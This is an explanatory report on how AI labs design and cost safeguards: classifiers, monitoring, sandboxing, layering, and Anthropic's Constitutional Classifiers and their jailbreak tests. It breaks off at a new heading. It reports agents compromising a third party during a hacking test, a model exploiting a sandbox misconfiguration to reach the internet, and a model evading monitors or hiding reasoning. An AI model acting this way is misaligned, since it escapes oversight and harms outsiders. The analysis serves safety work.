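# Lean and Robust AI Safeguards: What They Cost and Who Inside the Labs Argues for Each

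## What makes a safeguard lean or robust

AI safeguards are the measures that AI companies take to prevent, detect or limit harm from their models. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, companies use filters on what users type and what the model answers, automated review of the model's actions, limits on which computers it can reach, and staff who step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok) use some mix of these, and each has to decide how much is enough. A lean design has few mechanisms, each aimed at a specific harm, and adds more only when someone has shown they are needed. A robust design has several overlapping mechanisms, so that the failure of one does not cause harm.

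Real systems are usually lean in some respects and robust in others. Knowing all the places where a safeguard can go helps identify which respects are which.

### One request to a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write code that exploits a known security flaw in a web server. They may want to test their own server or break into someone else's. The main difficulty is that the request can be worded the same way in both cases.

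Developers can filter the training data months before anyone types the request, so that the model never learns some dangerous material. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on abilities that could cause severe harm, lists this as a possible safeguard, along with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Both are imprecise ways to handle the exploit request, because a model with no knowledge of exploits cannot help the server's owner either.

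Refusal training also happens before release. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests until it does so on its own. The usual way around it is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to avoid triggering the refusal. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field.

A company can also apply safeguards to accounts. It can verify a user's identity, reserve the strongest abilities for customers it trusts, ban people who break its rules, and vary the model's behavior by user. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. The company says it gives accounts it assesses as higher risk a more conservative model that refuses a broader range of security questions. As a result, an exploit request that succeeds from one account might fail from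 another.

Classifiers are models placed around the main model to label text or actions as allowed or not. Fortune (2025) compared them to extra security gates. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can run at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer entirely.

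An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in the main model's activations, the large arrays of internal numbers the model produces while processing a request. Because the main model has already done most of the computation, the probe adds little, and it needs less than a separate classifier that has to process the text again.

Review can continue after the user has the answer. The public log of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for a second, slower round of review. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a small model would quickly scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger model for detailed analysis. Anthropic also condenses individual interactions into summaries and analyzes the summaries together, which can expose a user who splits the exploit into twenty innocent-looking pieces.

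The last safeguard is human staff. Investigators can warn the user or ban the account, and if the user has found a new jailbreak, staff can retrain the classifiers against it. Under the 2024 plan, staff could adjust the model's prompt in the meantime if no patch was ready.

### One task for an agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a lab asks an agent to break into a practice server on a closed test network as a security exercise. The danger is that the agent goes beyond the exercise, even though nobody involved is malicious. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and datasets.

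Several of the chatbot's safeguards are of little use in this setting. The assignment is to hack a server, so an input classifier would flag the assignment itself, and a refusal would spoil the test. It matters more whether the model stays within its authorized limits when the task gets hard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment, the training of a model to behave as intended, as the company's primary lever against such misbehavior, with monitoring as an added layer.

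Isolation matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot. The lab can run the agent's code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no route to the internet, and give the agent few passwords and permissions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls that the company rebuilt after an incident so that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

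Another safeguard is monitoring, the automated review of an agent's actions and reasoning. At OpenAI, activation probes run on every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model produces. They send suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

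The main difference between safeguarding a model's answers and safeguarding an agent's actions is timing. A classifier can withhold a dangerous answer before anyone uses it, but an agent's action may do harm as soon as the agent takes it. Unless something else has already blocked the action, an alert half an hour later can only limit the damage.

### Scope, depth and coverage

A lab makes three separate choices that determine how lean or robust a safeguard is. Scope is the set of harms the safeguard addresses. Depth is the number of layers of protection against each harm. Coverage is the share of activity the lab checks.

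OpenAI's framework deliberately covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it creates a plausible, measurable and severe risk that did not exist before advanced AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but leaves political persuasion to OpenAI's other policies. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes usage rules using a far broader list, which covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm as well as harm to individual autonomy. However, OpenAI notes that its wider set of safeguards also deals with many lesser harms, and Anthropic also reserves its heaviest protections for a few dangers, so this difference in scope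 does not make OpenAI the lean company and Anthropic the robust one.

Defense in depth means stacking safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It is easy to overstate how much protection this adds, because it works only to the extent that the layers fail separately. When one weakness defeats several layers at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For example, a model could get past two monitors that both rely on its written reasoning by leaving out the incriminating part. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include such information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

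Coverage gets less attention than the other two, perhaps because a diagram of the safeguards doesn't show gaps in it. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest. Some runs in which models used tools had no monitoring, so better monitors would not have helped there unless someone had connected them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools.

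The three choices combine freely. These four designs are simplified, and a large lab may run all of them at once for different purposes.

| Scope | Depth | Coverage | Example | How harm can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One layer | Every upload | Comparing images with a database of known child abuse material | The image is new and not in the database |
| Narrow | Many layers | Every conversation | Refusal training, classifiers and later review, all aimed at weapons | The harm lies outside the chosen field, or one weakness defeats every layer |
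| Broad | One layer | Every conversation | Refusal training alone, for everything the usage rules forbid | One good jailbreak |
| Broad | Many layers | Some activity | Isolation and staged monitoring of agents, on the riskiest runs only | The trouble starts in a run that nobody monitors |

### False positives, misses and computing

Every safeguard that sorts activity into allowed and forbidden makes two kinds of error: false positives, where it flags or blocks harmless activity, and misses, where it lets harmful activity through. Most classifiers produce a score, and the lab picks a cut-off above which it acts. Lowering the cut-off catches more harm but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Changing the cut-off can't reduce both errors, so a lab that wants fewer of both needs a better classifier or a second check.

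*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance of one safeguard from Anthropic. After each answer, the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess whether the conversation was potentially harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this check on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier, neither figure reflects harm that both missed.

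Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose one in a thousand of a million conversations is harmful, a proportion chosen only for illustration. At the rates above, the check would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly thirteen false alarms for every real catch. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the flags are used. Self-assessment runs after the answer and gives each conversation a priority for human review, so a false alarm mostly takes up a reviewer's time. A classifier that blocks answers at the same false-alarm rate would withhold legitimate help in about 10,000 conversations.

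Safeguards also add compute overhead, which is the extra computing a safeguard needs as a percentage of the computing it protects. OpenAI estimates, for instance, that its research monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model as opposed to training it. Because the percentage doesn't apply to all of the company's computing, the total can't be worked out without knowing how much inference is monitored. The estimate also excludes delays, staff time and blocked work. Overhead depends heavily on a safeguard's design. Self-assessment adds little because the system still holds the processed conversation in memory, so the model only has to process a short instruction and write a few more tokens. A separate large model would have to process the conversation from the beginning.

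### The case for each design

Labs decide partly in advance how robust their safeguards must be. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs these safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

That still leaves open how many safeguards to build and how strict to make them. The best argument for restraint is that false positives block legitimate users, some of whom are doing safety work themselves. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems. If a safeguard stops a server's owner from testing the server, its flaws stay open to an attacker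 with other tools. OpenAI also warned users that its checks might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

Speed matters for a related reason. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing models step by step and learning about misuse from real use. On that view, a safeguard built before anyone has seen the misuse rests on a guess, and a lab may do better to wait until it can target the safeguard well. Simplicity also matters because staff have to maintain every layer, and a layer that looks stronger than it is can make them careless about the rest. The 2025 framework favors lean safeguards in one respect. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, is to keep any further measures "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

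The argument for a robust design is that any single mechanism can fail, and nobody knows beforehand which one will. OpenAI also makes this argument in the document that recommends learning from release. It expects no single measure to be the solution and borrows the practice of aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers layer defenses so that all of them would have to fail before an accident. One layer failed during OpenAI's own research in September 2026, when a model exploited a configuration error in its isolated environment and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. With isolation alone, the company might have learned of the breach much later.

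Another argument for robust safeguards is that, for a few harms, waiting until someone has shown a need would mean waiting for the catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. This seems right for an engineered epidemic but much less compelling for spam, where a lab can watch the problem grow and respond. A lab could therefore sensibly choose robust safeguards against epidemics and lean ones against spam.

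A safeguard layer is over-engineered if the other layers would have caught nearly everything it catches, or if the work it blocks and the computing it uses outweigh the harm it prevents. This depends on the particular layer and harm, so counting mechanisms can't establish it. A layer that has never fired may be useless, or it may be guarding against something rare. Each design in the cases from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI therefore has to be assessed separately.

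## How a certain cost is weighed against an uncertain loss

A safeguard immediately uses computing and staff time and blocks some work. In return, it lowers the chance of some harm and may help the lab avoid a rushed repair later. An expected-value calculation puts all of these on one scale and shows which numbers a lab would need, most of which it doesn't have.

### The break-even rule

Call the safeguard's yearly cost C and the loss from the harm L. The safeguard lowers the yearly probability of the harm by some amount, Δp. A lab that skips the safeguard may also have to add it later under pressure, after an incident or on a regulator's orders. Call the chance of such a forced retrofit q and its cost R. The safeguard pays if

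> C < Δp × L + q × R

Suppose a hypothetical lab spends $100 million a year on computing and is considering a monitor with a 20% overhead, which is OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its own research models. The monitor would cost $20 million a year. If the harm would cost $2 billion, the monitor has to cut its yearly probability by one percentage point to break even, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. If doing nothing also carries a 30% chance that the lab will have to retrofit a monitor later for $40 million, avoiding that is worth $12 million on average, more than half the monitor's cost. The reduction in harm then only has to cover the remaining $8 million, so a cut of 0.4 percentage points is enough.

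False positives add to the monitor's cost. If it also stops harmless work worth $10 million a year, the total cost is $30 million and the required reduction rises from 0.4 points to 0.9. A lab that counted only the computing bill would badly underestimate the required reduction.

The bigger problem is estimating Δp. Suppose the monitor would halve the yearly risk of an incident, whatever its starting level. That is worth $100 million a year if the starting risk is 10%, $20 million if it is 2%, and only $2 million if it is 0.2%. Whether the monitor is worth its cost therefore depends on the starting risk, which a lab can hardly estimate from experience. A lab with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an incident, and a lab with a 0.2% risk has a 98% chance. Ruling out a 1% risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an incident, and no lab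 keeps the same models for even a few years.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty across the field. Data on rare, severe harms are sparse or absent, so analysts may have to ask experts for estimates, and researchers know little about how well that works for advanced AI. The paper also warns that a single risk score can hide the uncertainty behind it. One remedy is to add a safety margin by acting as if the risk were somewhat higher than the estimate. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

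The rule is probably more useful if a lab works backwards, calculating the Δp needed to justify a safeguard and then asking whether it is believable. A safeguard can't remove more risk than exists, so nobody who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% should buy a monitor that must remove 0.4 percentage points to justify its cost. But for a $200 billion loss, which is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a $20 million safeguard needs to cut the yearly probability by only 0.01 percentage points. It would be hard to show either that any safeguard achieves this reduction or that the risk is too small for the reduction to matter.

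### Paying once or paying per use

The hypothetical monitor runs whenever the model does, so its cost grows with use. Other safeguards are mostly a one-time expense. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of one such safeguard, filtering training data. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A classifier placed around such a model is little use, since whoever downloads the model can leave the classifier out. They asked whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would stay ignorant of it.

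Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contain too few of these words to need further checking. The rest go to a small classifier, which selects the ones to remove. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse use the same design, called a cascade, to hold down their running cost. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the model.

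The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defenses, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not many, because an attacker who can run a hundred can usually run more. They think an attacker may have more trouble finding good text to train on.

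For a lab that spends $100 million on training, a filter at this price would have a one-time cost of under $1 million. The hypothetical monitor would cost $20 million every year, or $40 million if use doubles. The filter is far cheaper, but it protects against less. When O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered-out information into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. No defense they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents in the prompt.

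Filtering also seems to work against only some harms. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking, where attack and defense overlap, as an open question.

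False positives are also harder to fix when a safeguard is built into the model. If a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher, the lab can make an exception or retrain the classifier, but a model trained without virology data can't help any researcher with virology until the lab trains another model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use the filter's main weakness to get around this, by connecting the filtered model to a biology database for trusted users only.

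Their models were small, had no chat training and were tested only on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. There is some evidence that it would. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports experiments that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest of these models, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing the unwanted ability.

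### The arithmetic of layers

The benefit of adding safeguard layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, together they miss 10% of 10% of 10%, or 0.1%. But if each layer misses 10% when tested alone and 5% of attempts defeat all three, perhaps because one jailbreak works on every model in the stack, together they miss about 5%. That is fifty times the rate for independent layers.

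The table shows the value of each added layer, assuming a 2% yearly chance of an attempt that would cause a $2 billion loss if nothing stopped it. That is an expected loss of $40 million a year.

| Layers | Joint miss rate, independent | Yearly value of the last layer added | Joint miss rate, 5% shared | Yearly value of the last layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $36 million | 10% | $36 million |
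| 2 | 1% | $3.6 million | 5.3% | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | $0.36 million | 5.01% | $0.1 million |

Even with perfect independence, each layer is worth a tenth as much as the one before it, which is a good argument for lean design when the loss is moderate. If the loss were $200 billion, every value would be a hundred times larger, and a third layer would be worth $36 million a year if independent, or $10 million with the shared weakness.

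Adding a fourth or a tenth layer would not bring the miss rate below 5%. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, proves that more layers can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of cases with a common cause. A lab in this position should work on the common cause, for example by using models from different developers or trained on different data.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much safeguards overlap when they check the actions of AI agents, using 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past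 both the rules and one judge, very close to the rate expected under independence. By Yang's measure, two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules and a judge were worth about 1.8 to 2.1.

A safeguard's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. When Yang extended the pattern-matching rules to cover more cloud-computing attacks, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the actions that three AI judges had all missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, still caught a few that three judges had missed. This matters for cost because pattern-matching needs almost no computing, while a second AI judge needs much more.

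An important limit of these results is that nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and on one unfamiliar set of actions the rules missed 53% even without an attacker. Yang also couldn't establish why the judges fail together, though some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for every judge. A lab deciding whether to buy a second judge doesn't need to know the cause, since the joint miss rate is the same either way.

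Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Nogueira and colleagues later found much the same with twelve AI models writing code. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

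### Why independence costs more

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for making a model behave well against seven conditions that might defeat them, to find which techniques would fail together. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, relies on argument and includes no experiments.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way labs already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favors the better ones. The second technique works the same way but uses ratings from another AI. The third, weak-to-strong generalization, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three share almost all their failure conditions, so a lab that used all three could have little more protection than a lab that used one. Each could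 fail if AI abilities became extreme or jumped suddenly, if a model learned early on to fake good behavior, or if good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations. Each also depends on work being easier to judge than to do, and none reliably prevents bad training in one narrow area from causing misbehavior in general.

The techniques that avoid most of these conditions impose a high "safety tax", as Dung and Mai call it. Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals, would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to break each task into smaller ones. Dung and Mai treat a lab's unwillingness to accept the safety tax as a failure condition in its own right. They expect private labs to avoid the techniques with the highest tax for fear of falling behind, and suggest that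 publicly funded projects might adopt them.

As a cheaper option, Dung and Mai recommend combining debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns behind a model's behavior. For nearly every condition on the list, at least one of the two techniques holds up. But only debate copes with deception, and only representation engineering copes with collusion between AIs, so the lab would have a single layer of protection against each of those dangers. Some of the individual judgments are also shaky. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but list it as prone to neither in their summary table.

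They deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls around the model. These controls work so differently from training that they may be the easiest way for a lab to get some independence between its safeguards.

### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

An extra layer of safeguards can waste money, and Scott Sagan argued that it can also reduce safety. His 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, examined the push after the September 11 attacks to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and gave three reasons why more guards might make the facilities less secure.

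Sagan gives three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. The first is common-cause failure, where the added component itself can bring down the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all of them, but more likely to have one catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers. The second is shirking, since people take less care when they believe others are also checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. The third is overconfidence, because people who feel safer take bigger risks.

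Norman adds a fourth reason, which relates to false positives. When security gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers defeat it by propping open locked doors or writing down long passwords. Under the break-even rule, a safeguard that blocks too much harmless work therefore costs more and prevents less loss.

A classifier works the same whether or not another is running, but the people around it may become less careful. For instance, a reviewer might approve a case on the assumption that an automated check would have caught anything serious. Overconfidence seems the most relevant of Sagan's reasons to AI, because labs use safeguards to justify releasing more capable models. If a safeguard is weaker than the lab believes, the release may add more risk than the safeguard removes. Ziosi and colleagues raise this concern about unlearning, which attackers can often reverse.

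Bunn (2004) gives the most detailed of several replies to Sagan. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* accepts the warning but denies that it amounts to a case against more guards. Bunn points out that Sagan's result depends on assumptions nobody had measured. In one of Sagan's models, each added guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, and the whole force becomes useless at six guards. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective and stays there. Larger forces can also require two people for every critical task, and one traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. Bunn proposes staging mock attacks to see how forces of different sizes perform.

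Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation and found support for two of them. Infiltration made security rise and then fall as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overconfidence did not cause this reversal, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, which makes a reversal less surprising. Ghaffarzadegan also summarizes other replies to Sagan, including Yellman's view that Sagan overstated the dangers of redundancy and Carroll's that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe.

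Bunn's advice to test seems right for AI, where it is also easier to follow. A lab can attack its own safeguards thousands of times, with and without a given layer, and count the attacks that get through.

### Missing numbers in the labs' frameworks

Labs seldom publish that kind of evidence in the policies meant to govern these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, while Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%.

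Their results on safeguards closely match the terms of the break-even rule. Some companies describe L. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, and xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. None states what probability of such harm it would accept. For Δp, the researchers found no company that proved its safeguards were sufficient to meet its own thresholds, and none that set a measurable target for them, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

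The scores cover what companies had committed to in writing by 2025. A lab may do more in practice than its framework promises, so a low score isn't evidence of weak safeguards. It does mean that an outsider couldn't check from these documents whether a lab's layers were worth their cost. The researchers estimate that a company adopting the best practice already found among its peers would score 54%, so companies could close some of the gap without new science.

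### The value of waiting

A lab that expects to learn more soon may do better to wait. Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 million that the lab can't recover, and a test next year will show whether the danger is real. The lab thinks the odds are even. Waiting saves $15 million on average, because in half of cases there is no danger and the lab never builds the safeguard. In the other half, the lab goes a year without protection. If the possible loss is $2 billion, waiting is better as long as a real danger would bring less than a 1.5% chance of that loss during the year. If the possible loss is $200 billion, the limit drops to 0.015%.

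This argument for delay applies to money that the lab can't recover. If a monitor proves unnecessary, the lab can switch it off and lose only what it has spent so far, and while the monitor runs, it provides evidence about how people misuse the model. Safeguards with per-use costs may therefore be better to start early, even if they cost more in the long run.

Waiting for more information also assumes that it will arrive before the harm does, and for an engineered epidemic it might not. Stelling and colleagues note that even testing may not provide that information, because an AI system might conceal a dangerous ability from its testers.

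A lab that waits should also expect a retrofit to go worse than a planned installation. Sagan observed that leaders must be seen to act after a disaster, even when its causes are unclear. Bunn cites interview evidence that, when regulators ordered more security after September 11, guards at some American nuclear plants worked longer hours and new recruits got lighter background checks and less training. If AI labs behave similarly, R is larger than the cost of the same safeguard installed as planned. As a middle course, Dung and Mai suggest developing some methods in advance and holding them in reserve until conditions change.

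### Harm to outsiders

The break-even rule gives different answers depending on whose losses it counts. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, patients and the hospital bear most of the damage. Suppose the invented lab would bear only 10% of the $2 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers. For the lab, L is then $200 million. With the retrofit included and false positives left out, the monitor has to cut the yearly probability by 4 percentage points instead of 0.4. If the true reduction is between those figures, the monitor is worth its cost to society but not to the lab, so a company can reach the lean answer without being careless or wrong about the risk.

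False positives push somewhat in the other direction, because they also harm outsiders. When a safeguard stops a hospital from finding flaws in its own network, the hospital is worse off, but the lab may lose very little. Still, a blocked customer knows immediately and can complain or switch to a competitor, while the future victims of an attack don't know they will be victims. The overall bias is therefore probably towards too little protection.

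Law can shift some of the loss back to the company. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. One such fine would hardly affect a decision about a $20 million monitor. Competition weakens the incentive further. The same researchers found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses allowing them to consider rivals' weaker safeguards when judging their own.

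In other dangerous industries, regulators make this choice instead of companies. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat an attack of a size the regulator specifies. Bunn describes setting that size as a political process that balances operators' costs against the risk society accepts. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic aviation accidents may happen. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds and apply them in different ways.

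## Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has published figures on the computing they use, the work they block and their failures. The first version, from early 2025, needed a lot of computing. A redesign in January 2026 cut that by more than 95%, and is probably the best public evidence that engineers can make a robust safeguard that needs little computing.

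### Training a classifier from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-English rules about which content to allow and which to block. One example in Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned such rules into a classifier. They start with a language model that has not been trained to refuse. It writes requests in every category the rules cover, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the content whatever the wording. Another model generates new attacks, which are added to the examples. The researchers then mix in harmless requests from contractors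 and train a version of Claude to distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

The rules about permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry can easily learn to block chemistry in general, and Sharma and colleagues found it essential to specify what was allowed. Written rules also make the system quick to change, because researchers can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples rather than collecting them by hand.

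The 2025 design used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a cut-off. Users could therefore start reading immediately, without waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

### The 2025 prototype and the revised system

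Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers in different ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Human testers tried to bypass the first, a prototype, while the best-known figures come from automated tests of the second.

The researchers set the prototype's cut-offs to catch as much as possible. They invited 405 people to break it, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got answers to six questions, even with several methods combined.

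Partial success matters less if building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and so only a 0.6% chance of getting one at all ten steps. They call the model illustrative. Its assumption that the steps are independent seems optimistic, because a jailbreak that has worked once may well work again.

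The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

A sample of the attack prompts roughly shows what each layer contributed. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against a model with refusal training. Adding the classifier on requests cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers cut it to 0.5%. The answer classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers, but this lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the request classifier.

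The revised system used smaller classifiers and a narrower set of rules that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers greatly expanded the rules on harmless content. They also set a limit on false positives, then chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks without exceeding it. In automated tests on machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant.

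Narrow rules helped keep that last figure low. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's wider rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Even with the narrow rules, people asking about chemistry got more false positives than other users.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week four people had, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions to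 learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in normal use.

Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, when it decided to apply stronger protection to a new model before the risk was proven. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards met the stricter standard in the company's policy.

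### Judging the question and the answer together

The 2025 design did worse in later tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 queries to the older system. Four worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of those four.

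One cause was that the older system checked the request and the answer separately, and some exchanges are recognizable as harmful only when the two are read together. The researchers therefore switched to a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and then keeps checking the answer in light of it. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by slightly more than half. Only one attack worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find. However, a larger classifier now had to read every answer, so the safeguard needed 50% more computing than before.

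Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable, which gives some protection. Two of the attacks on the older system cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests to them that somebody could find an attack that leaves more of the model's ability intact.

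### The cost of a cascade

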